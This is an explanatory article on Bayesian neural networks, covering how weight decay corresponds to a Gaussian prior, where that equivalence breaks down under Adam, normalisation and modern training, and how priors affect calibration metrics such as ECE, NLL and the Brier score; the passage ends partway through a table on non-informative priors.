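# Weight decay, Gaussian priors and non-informative priors in Bayesian neural networks, and their effect on calibration

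## What are a prior, a Bayesian neural network and calibration?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The modeller chooses a distribution before seeing any data, called the prior, and the training data then turn this prior into a posterior. A prediction is an average over many versions of the network, each with weights from the posterior. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. It is appealing largely because of how it handles uncertainty. When the data are consistent with several answers, networks that fit the data equally well will disagree, and their average will be less confident than the individual networks typically are.

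The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step of ordinary training, steers the network towards the most probable weights given the data and such a prior. Training without weight decay corresponds to a flat prior, whose density is the same at every weight value. These choices affect calibration, which is how closely a network's reported confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, which needs reliable confidence because control should pass to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low.

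### A small classifier and its loss

Take a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It receives the pixels of an image, $x$, and produces ten raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, the logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. A network can therefore become more confident by scaling up its logits, without changing any of its predictions.

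Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ over the $n$ training examples. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if the network gives its correct class probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the network gives it probability 0.01. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of the individual probabilities. That product, as a function of the weights, is the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, where $D$ is the training data. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood divided by $n$, and minimising it gives the maximum-likelihood weights.

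### From one set of weights to a distribution

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior $p(w)$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator does not depend on the weights; it only makes the posterior integrate to one. Most work uses an isotropic Gaussian prior, which *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) calls the *de facto* standard. Under this prior, the weights are independent, and each has mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$, called the prior variance.

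The Bayesian average weighs the prediction of every possible set of weights by its posterior probability. In practice a mean over $S$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior stands in for the integral:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the output probabilities of its sampled networks, not their weights. If three sampled networks give the class "7" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.45, their average is 0.78.

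A cheaper course is to keep only the single set of weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\right]$$

Under a flat prior the second term is constant, so the MAP estimate is the same as the maximum likelihood estimate. The MAP estimate can be a poor summary of the posterior, because in many dimensions the point of highest density can lie far from most of the probability. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) describes this problem for the standard Gaussian prior, which pushes the mass of the posterior onto a thin spherical shell. With 90,000 weights and a standard deviation of 1, nearly every draw from that prior lies about 300 units from zero, although its density is highest at zero. A prior can therefore affect the MAP estimate and the Bayesian average differently,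 and evidence about one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

### Four ways to reach the posterior

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so everyone who computes a Bayesian average relies on some approximation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its slide over a surface whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for errors in the simulation, so that in the long run the samples come from the exact posterior. HMC needs a great deal of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, with the work spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

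Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo computes each gradient on a small random batch, as ordinary training does, and adds just enough noise to keep the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling in one minimum. Its samples are somewhat biased because it uses batches and normally omits the accept-or-reject step. It takes far less computation than HMC. Fortuin and colleagues drew 300 samples from 2,700 passes through the data.

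Mean-field variational inference looks for the closest match to the posterior among distributions that give each weight its own independent Gaussian. This doubles the number of learned parameters, since each weight needs a mean and a variance. The approximation also cannot represent correlations between weights, a limitation that *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) stresses.

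The Laplace approximation approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with a spread that matches the curvature of the log posterior there. It can be applied after ordinary training, but it describes the posterior only near a single peak.

The inference method matters for any claim about priors. When Fortuin and colleagues repeated one of their image experiments with mean-field variational inference, all the priors they tried performed about the same, whereas sampling had shown clear differences. They suspect that the mean-field approximation is too crude for the prior to have much effect. Finding no difference between priors with such a method is therefore weak evidence that the prior does not matter.

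One more adjustable number appears throughout this literature, the posterior temperature $T$. It changes the posterior to

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\right]^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is Bayes' rule. At $T=0.1$ it is the posterior from counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at the MAP estimate, so lowering $T$ from 1 towards 0 moves from the Bayesian average to a single network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that some networks predict better at $T$ below 1, which is called the cold posterior effect. Posterior temperature is unrelated to temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant to improve its calibration.

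### Measuring calibration

When a perfectly calibrated classifier makes predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 out of 100 are correct, and its accuracy matches its confidence at every other level too. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is below its accuracy. The same network can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

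Since confidence varies continuously, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and one has to group them. The standard procedure divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and compares, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence bin by bin; a calibrated network follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ test predictions:

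$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 and 40 at confidence 0.65. It gets 51 of the 60 right, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gets 26 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.65, so there is no gap. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

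### What ECE misses

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were right, the network would be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.65, and its ECE would rise to 0.12. But with only two bins, one below 0.5 and one above, all 100 predictions would fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.83, so the ECE would be zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how opposite errors can be hidden within a bin in this way. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE, because each holds so few predictions that chance gaps between confidence and accuracy look like miscalibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that no number of bins is best in every setting. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model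 GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test changed by up to about 13 per cent of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences bunched at a few values near the top of the scale. Small image classifiers that are nearly always highly confident can have the same problem, so a small difference in ECE between two priors may come from the binning.

ECE also takes no account of how useful the confidences are. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that a classifier with constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy has no calibration error at all, though its confidence never helps anyone tell a good prediction from a bad one. Two other measures guard against this. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy again, now on test data. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes:

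$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(y=k \mid x_i) - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

with $K$ classes and $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Some writers leave out the division by $K$, which rescales the score without changing any ranking. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. Lower is better for both.

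The table compares three classifiers on a two-class task. Each makes 100 predictions and gets 77 right.

| Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60 predictions (51 right), 0.65 on 40 (26 right) | 0.06 | 0.555 | 0.1735 |
| 0.85 on the same 60, 0.65 on the same 40 | 0 | 0.513 | 0.1675 |
| 0.77 on all 100 | 0 | 0.539 | 0.1771 |

ECE cannot separate the last two rows, while NLL and the Brier score are both better for the classifier that distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. The overconfident classifier has the worst NLL, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes, but it has a better Brier score than the constant classifier. Both NLL and the Brier score depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a study of priors needs to report them alongside ECE, not instead of it.

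Finally, a calibration score applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. Guo and colleagues assume that training and test images come from the same distribution. Fortuin and colleagues measured the calibration of their digit classifiers on rotated digits, which deliberately differ from the training data. A prior may give good calibration on one kind of test data and poor calibration on the other.

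### Two small networks

The two architectures that Fortuin and colleagues compare on handwritten digits serve well as standard examples. The images come from MNIST, a collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel digits. In words, the fully connected network runs as follows:

784 pixel values → 100 units with ReLU → 100 units with ReLU → 10 logits → softmax

Every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before it. ReLU, the step that follows, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The convolutional network has this shape:

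28×28 image → 64 filters of 3×3 with ReLU → 2×2 max-pooling → 64 filters of 3×3 with ReLU → 2×2 max-pooling → one fully connected layer → 10 logits → softmax

A filter is a small patch of weights that slides over the image and applies the same weighted sum at every position. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the height and width of the image.

Sharing weights greatly reduces their number. The first layer of the fully connected network has 78,400 weights, while the first layer of the convolutional network has 576. The same prior variance also has a different effect in each network, because a unit in the first fully connected layer adds up 784 weighted pixels and a first-layer filter adds up only nine. With inputs of similar size, equal prior variances would give the fully connected unit's sum roughly 87 times the variance of the filter's.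 Fortuin and colleagues avoid this by using a weight initialisation rule from Kaiming He and colleagues, which makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

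## Why is weight decay the same as a Gaussian prior, and where does the equivalence stop?

Weight decay is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior when plain gradient descent minimises the penalised loss to find the MAP estimate. The equivalence does not extend to the Bayesian average, and it is even less exact in most current training, which departs from plain gradient descent.

### From the prior to the shrinking step

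Give each of a network's $d$ weights an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The joint density is a product of $d$ Gaussian densities:

$$p(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{w_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

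The last term does not depend on the weights, so it has no influence on which weights are best. Finding the MAP estimate then amounts to minimising

$$U(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|w\|^2$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Wenzel and colleagues call $U$ the posterior energy, because the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-U}$. Training software usually works with the mean loss and not the sum. Dividing by $n$ rescales the whole surface and leaves its minimum where it was:

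$$\frac{U(w)}{n} = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}$$

Here $L$ is the mean cross-entropy. The second term is the L2 penalty, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w\right) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w)$$

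Each training step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then moves it against the gradient of the loss. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the factor is 0.99995, so a weight that had no effect on the loss would lose 39 per cent of its size in 10,000 steps. Training settles where $\nabla L(w) = -\lambda w$, so a weight stays large only if shrinking it would raise the loss enough to offset the smaller penalty.

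Other priors produce other penalties in the same way. For example, the Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, leads to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023, *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*). As the variance $\sigma^2$ of the Gaussian prior grows without limit, $\lambda$ falls to zero, leaving training without weight decay.

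### Converting a decay coefficient into a prior variance

Solving for the variance gives $\sigma^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$. Some typical values:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Training examples $n$ | Prior variance $\sigma^2$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.00012 | 40,960 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.000017 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |

With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a prior variance of 1 corresponds to a weight decay thirty times weaker than the common setting of 0.0005.

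The formula holds only for the objective written above, and conventions vary. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, use the same form, a mean loss with $\lambda/2$ in front of the squared norm. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, sum the loss over the examples and leave out the half, and so does van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. The same number then means something very different:

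| Objective | Prior variance | For $\lambda = 0.0005$, $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss $+ \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(n\lambda)$ | 0.04 |
| Mean loss $+ \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(2n\lambda)$ | 0.02 |
| Summed loss $+ \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/\lambda$ | 2,000 |
| Summed loss $+ \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(2\lambda)$ | 1,000 |

Confusing the summed loss with the mean loss turns a fairly narrow prior into a practically flat one. The factor of two matters less, but it is easy to miss.

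The conversion from weight decay to prior variance can also depend on the learning rate $\eta$. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) traces the original form of weight decay to Hanson and Pratt (1988). In that form, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda$, so the matching L2 coefficient is $\lambda/\eta$. The PyTorch library multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$ by default, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) notes. At a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, the L2 coefficient is 0.005 under the original form and 0.0005 under PyTorch's. On 50,000 examples, the prior variance is then 0.004 instead of 0.04. Under the original form, the implied prior also narrows if the learning rate falls during training.

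Experiments that vary the amount of data also change the prior if they keep the weight decay fixed. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 500 raises the prior variance from 0.04 to 4. Keeping the prior fixed would require a decay a hundred times stronger. Batch size doesn't affect the prior. Wenzel and colleagues stress that the log prior has weight $1/n$ however many examples a batch contains.

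Using one decay coefficient also assumes that all weights have the same prior variance. If the prior variance is inversely proportional to a layer's number of inputs, as in the experiments of Fortuin and colleagues, each layer needs its own $\lambda$. In their small fully connected network for MNIST, the first layer has 784 inputs and the second has 100, so the first would need 7.84 times as much decay. Practitioners often exempt some parameters, such as biases, from decay, which gives those parameters a flat prior even if no one intended it.

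### From a heuristic to a prior

People used weight decay to reduce overfitting before it had a Bayesian interpretation. In the talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) lists small networks, weight decay and early stopping as the usual defences against overfitting around 1990. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) shows mathematically that, in a linear network, weight decay removes the components of the weight vector that the data do not determine, and that a well-chosen amount also suppresses some of the effect of noise in the training targets.

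At about the same time, Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, interpreted their complexity penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) made the idea systematic by using Bayesian model comparison to choose the size and type of weight decay terms, which people had previously set by trial and error. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* reached the same penalty from information theory, because encoding weights under a zero-mean Gaussian takes a number of bits that grows linearly with the sum of their squares. Treating decay as a prior also opened the choice of prior to debate, and Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued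 for a Laplace prior over the Gaussian. Neal's 1995 work focused on averaging over the whole posterior, in which the decay term is only one component.

### The peak of the posterior and its spread

The derivation finds the peak of the posterior but does not determine its width. At temperature $T$ the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-U(w)/T}$, and dividing $U$ by a positive constant does not move its minimum. For example, setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting each data point ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. These two changes cancel in the decay coefficient, since $1/(10n \times \sigma^2/10) = 1/(n\sigma^2)$. The same trained network is therefore at the peak of a whole family of posteriors, some very narrow and some very broad.

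The MAP estimate and the Bayesian average can give very different predictions. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 2 at its MAP estimate, for a confidence of 0.88. If the posterior spreads that logit around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayesian average is 0.87, but with a standard deviation of 3 it is 0.72. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, proposed averaging for this reason and called the result a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs.

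Kobialka and colleagues analyse a toy network in which the gap is extreme. It has one input, one output and $M$ hidden units without an activation function, so it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x$$

and all its weights together only set one slope, $\beta$. Reversing the signs of both weights of a hidden unit leaves the function unchanged. The posterior is symmetric under that reversal, and the posterior mean of every weight is exactly zero, even when the slope is not. Among networks with the right slope, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as $M$ grows. With $M = 100$, a slope of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the smallest weights that produce the slope have a squared norm of 2. A typical draw from the posterior has a squared norm of about 200. Weight decay steers towards the first kind of network, and the Bayesian average consists almost entirely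 of the second.

### Rewriting the weights moves the peak

A probability density depends on the coordinates in which one writes it. If $\theta' = R(\theta)$ is a new, invertible way of writing a weight $\theta$, the density picks up a factor for the stretching of the axis:

$$p'(\theta') = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta}\right|^{-1}$$

When $R$ is not linear, this factor varies with the weights and can shift the maximum. Qiu and colleagues give the example $\theta' = 1/\theta$. A standard Gaussian prior on $\theta$ becomes a density over $\theta'$ that, written in terms of $\theta$, is proportional to $\theta^2 e^{-\theta^2/2}$. This density is zero at $\theta = 0$ and highest at $\theta = \pm 1.41$, so the MAP estimate no longer favours small weights, even though the probabilistic model has not changed. When they fitted noisy points from a simple curve using both $\theta$ and $\theta'$,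 the MAP estimate in $\theta'$ gave a less smooth function that used more of the model's components. They also show that the change of coordinates $\theta' = (\theta - \theta_0)^3$ makes any chosen value $\theta_0$ the MAP estimate, whatever the data.

The Bayesian average does not have this problem, because it integrates over probability and the stretching factor cancels against the change in the volume element. One could instead look for the most probable function, but Qiu and colleagues found that for nearly all common neural networks this objective has trivial solutions with infinite density, so it also needs to be modified.

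Writing the same function with more weights and putting a Gaussian prior on each changes the prior over functions as well as the coordinates. Kobialka and colleagues write a slope $\beta$ as a product $w_1 w_2$. For a given slope, the penalty $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is smallest when the two factors have equal size, where it equals $|\beta|$. Squared penalties on the factors thus become an absolute-value penalty on the slope. Suppose the data term is $\frac{1}{2}(\beta - b)^2$ and the decay coefficient is 0.5. For $b = 0.3$, decay on $\beta$ gives a slope of 0.2, and decay on the two factors gives 0. For $b = 3$, the slopes are 2 and 2.5. Layers of a neural network multiply one another in the same way, so knowing that the weights have a Gaussian prior reveals little about the function unless one also knows the architecture.

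### L2 penalty and decoupled decay under Adam

The Adam optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the L2 penalty is added to the loss, its gradient $\lambda w$ is divided too, so a weight whose gradients are typically ten times larger shrinks about ten times more slowly. Decoupled weight decay instead multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ in a separate step, so all weights shrink at the same relative rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient makes the two procedures identical when an optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. In their image classification experiments, the decoupled version, which they named AdamW, lowered test error by about 15 per cent in relative terms, and the best decay depended much less on the learning rate.

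What prior does AdamW imply? Suppose the gradient scales $s_j$ were fixed numbers. AdamW would then come to rest where the loss gradient for weight $j$ equals $-\lambda s_j w_j$. That is the minimum of

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j s_j w_j^2$$

and so the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with a separate variance, $1/(n\lambda s_j)$, for each weight. Weights with large gradients have a narrower prior. Loshchilov and Hutter give a result of this kind, and caution that real optimisers change the scales at every step. The scales also come from the training data, whereas a prior has to be settled before the data arrive. Adam with a plain L2 penalty, by contrast, has the same resting points as the penalised loss, since dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change where it is zero. The version with the better test error is therefore the one further from the ordinary Gaussian prior.

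Loshchilov and Hutter give another Bayesian explanation of AdamW, taken from work by Aitchison. It treats training as repeatedly estimating the best value of each weight, which changes as the other weights change. The model assumes that this value also moves slightly towards zero between steps, and decoupled decay follows from that assumption. But the assumption describes change from one step to the next, and it doesn't specify a distribution over the weights before training.

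*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that even momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, breaks the step-by-step identity between weight decay and an L2 penalty. With a momentum of 0.9, that sum amplifies a steady gradient tenfold. The gradient of an L2 penalty is amplified along with the loss gradient, but decoupled decay is not. Decoupled decay therefore settles at the same weights as an L2 penalty with a tenth of the coefficient, which implies a prior variance ten times larger.

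Researchers disagree about why AdamW does better than Adam with an L2 penalty. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that AdamW's weight decay drives the layers towards a uniform balance between weights and gradients, while Adam with an L2 penalty does not. It conjectures that this balance is a major reason for the difference. D'Angelo and colleagues, however, obtained the benefit of weight decay with a simple L2 penalty too when they trained a small language model.

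### Normalisation layers make the weight scale irrelevant

Batch normalisation, a standard component of larger image classifiers, subtracts the batch average from a unit's weighted sum and divides by the batch standard deviation. Doubling all the unit's incoming weights doubles both the sum and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The weights can likewise shrink, taking the L2 penalty towards zero, without changing the function. Van Laarhoven concluded that the penalty has no regularising effect in such layers.

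Under a Gaussian prior, shrinking the weights of a normalised layer leaves the likelihood unchanged and raises the prior density, so the posterior density keeps rising as the weights approach zero and no MAP estimate exists. The prior variance of those weights has no effect on the exact Bayesian average, because only the direction of the weight vector affects the function, and a Gaussian with equal variances makes all directions equally likely whatever its width. The prior variance still matters for any layer without normalisation, often including the last one, which produces the logits.

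Decay nevertheless changes how such networks train. If the weights are $\alpha$ times larger, the gradient is $\alpha$ times smaller, and a step of a given size turns the weight vector by a smaller angle. Van Laarhoven combines the two effects into an effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because rescaling them does not change the network's output. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weight vector slightly, while decay shortens it. Under plain stochastic gradient descent these changes cancel when $\|w\|$ is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. The effective learning rate is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so stronger decay raises it. (The paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which does not follow from its own formula for the norm.)

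Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network of four convolutional layers. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as the product rule predicts. Rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update almost eliminated the effect of $\lambda$, except at very large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) supports the same account with a larger network on CIFAR-100. Without decay, growing weights reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of ten within 50 passes through the data, and the schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of the gain in test performance from decay.

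The scale of the weights in a normalised layer does not affect the network's predictions, but it can distort uncertainty estimates. The Laplace approximation depends on the curvature of the loss, which is sharper when these weights are smaller. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, show that weight decay can inflate the predicted uncertainty in this way, so two networks that make identical predictions can receive different error bars.

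Neither of the small MNIST networks has normalisation layers, so weight decay does restrain the functions they compute. Its effect there is weak evidence of what the same $\lambda$ would do in a normalised network.

### Early stopping and data augmentation

The derivation assumes that training reaches the minimum. People often stop earlier, when error on held-out data begins to rise, and weights that started small have not yet reached their optimum. The effect is similar to weight decay but not identical. For a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, 20 steps of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 cover 88 per cent of the distance to the optimum in the steep direction and 18 per cent in the shallow one. An L2 penalty would need $\lambda = 0.14$ to produce the first figure and $\lambda = 0.45$ to produce the second, so no single Gaussian variance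 matches both.

*A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter* (Rögnvaldsson, 1998) uses the resemblance between early stopping and weight decay to give a rule of thumb for $\lambda$. The rule divides the norm of the loss gradient at the early stopping point by the norm of $2w$. It follows because, with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, the loss gradient equals $-2\lambda w$ at a minimum of the penalized loss. The estimate would be exact only if the gradient at the stopping point were directly opposite to $w$, which early stopping does not ensure.

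Data augmentation also makes $n$, the number of training examples, ambiguous. Image classifiers commonly train on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each picture. These copies add some information, but they are not independent examples, as the likelihood requires. Wenzel and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian work counted the data 5 or 10 times to account for this. Counting 50,000 images as 500,000 lowers the prior variance that corresponds to $\lambda = 0.0005$ from 0.04 to 0.004. The theory does not determine which count is right, so a study that uses augmentation has no uniquely correct conversion between weight decay and prior variance.

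### What decay does in current training

Most recent research on weight decay treats it as a control on the optimiser. Experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues show why the prior is an incomplete explanation even for image classifiers. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same $\lambda$ and different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate for all runs. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same posterior density, but different test errors. They conjecture, with experimental support but no proof, that decay keeps the loss from falling to zero, which preserves noise in the gradients, and that this noise leads to functions less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

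The conversion formula breaks down in language models. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 3.3 billion tokens, using $\lambda = 0.1$ in some runs. With $n$ as the number of tokens, $\sigma^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$ gives those runs a prior standard deviation of about 0.00006. At their learning rate, a formula from Kosson and colleagues predicts that AdamW's growth and shrinkage of the weights balance when a typical weight is about 0.08, more than a thousand times the prior standard deviation. AdamW's gradient scaling would widen the implied prior, but by an amount that depends on the data and changes during training.

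The models also had little overfitting for a prior to prevent, since they trained on most text about once and the gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the whole loss curve without decay by matching the effective learning rate of the decayed run, but this required 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the run without decay diverged, so decay also stabilised training in a way that a learning-rate schedule did not replace.

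Kosson and colleagues reach a similar view from LLaMA-type models with up to a billion weights. They describe decay as a second learning rate, and in their account only the product $\eta\lambda$ determines how fast the weights change relative to their size at equilibrium. Results on whether decay helps are mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion weights converged faster without decay on a single pass through 96 billion tokens, but that decay helped when training repeated one billion tokens 96 times. If decay mainly resets the learning rate, mixed results are unsurprising, because the value of decay then depends on how good the learning-rate schedule already was. The repeated-data result is closer to the classical role of preventing overfitting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports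 that models pretrained with larger decay gained more from later finetuning, a benefit that pretraining alone does not reveal.

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, goes furthest in separating weight decay from the prior. For a one-dimensional loss $\frac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$, whose minimum is at $c$, gradient descent with constant decay $\lambda$ converges to $ac/(a+\lambda)$ instead. This is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, but Apte treats the shift as an unwanted bias because the aim is to minimise the unpenalised loss. Muon, an optimiser that many developers have adopted since 2025, takes steps of bounded size however large the gradient is. Constant decay therefore confines the weight matrix to a ball of radius $1/\lambda$, with size measured by the matrix's largest singular value. In Apte's simulations, the loss levelled off at the lowest value attainable inside the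 ball. Decay under Muon thus acts more like a prior that is flat inside the ball and zero outside it than like a Gaussian.

Apte's remedy multiplies the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so the decay fades as training ends. On the largest model tested, with 932 million weights, this reached the same validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Apte proves that plain gradient descent with this fading decay converges to the minimum of the original loss when that loss is strongly convex. Although the decay affects the whole course of training, training still ends at the maximum-likelihood weights, the same answer that a flat prior gives.

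## What can a "non-informative" prior mean for the weights of a network?

A flat prior is the simplest way to express ignorance about weights, but neural network researchers use the term "non-informative" for four densities, which differ even for a single weight.

The flat prior, $p(w) \propto 1$, is improper because its integral over all weights is infinite, so one cannot sample a network from it. Bayes' rule still gives a proper posterior if the likelihood has a finite integral over the weights.

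The usual practical substitute is a wide Gaussian prior, which is proper and almost flat near zero. With a standard deviation of 100, its density at $w = 1$ is only 0.005 per cent lower than at $w = 0$, but just 0.8 per cent of draws fall between $-1$ and $1$.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that does not depend on how one writes the parameters. Its density is

$$p_J(w) \propto \sqrt{\det I(w)}, \qquad I_{jk}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y}\!\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_i, w)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_i, w)}{\partial w_k}\right]$$

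where the expectation runs over the labels that a network with weights $w$ would itself generate. The matrix $I(w)$, the Fisher information, measures how much the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The Jeffreys prior is high where a small change alters the predictions a lot.

The log-uniform prior, $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$, spreads its mass evenly over orders of magnitude, so weights between 0.001 and 0.01 receive as much mass as weights between 10 and 100. Like the flat prior, it is improper.

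A classifier with two classes and a single logit $z$ shows how far apart these ideas are. It gives the "yes" class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and one can be ignorant about $p$ or about $z$:

| Prior | Density over the probability $p$ | Chance that confidence exceeds 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over the probability | constant | 0.02 |
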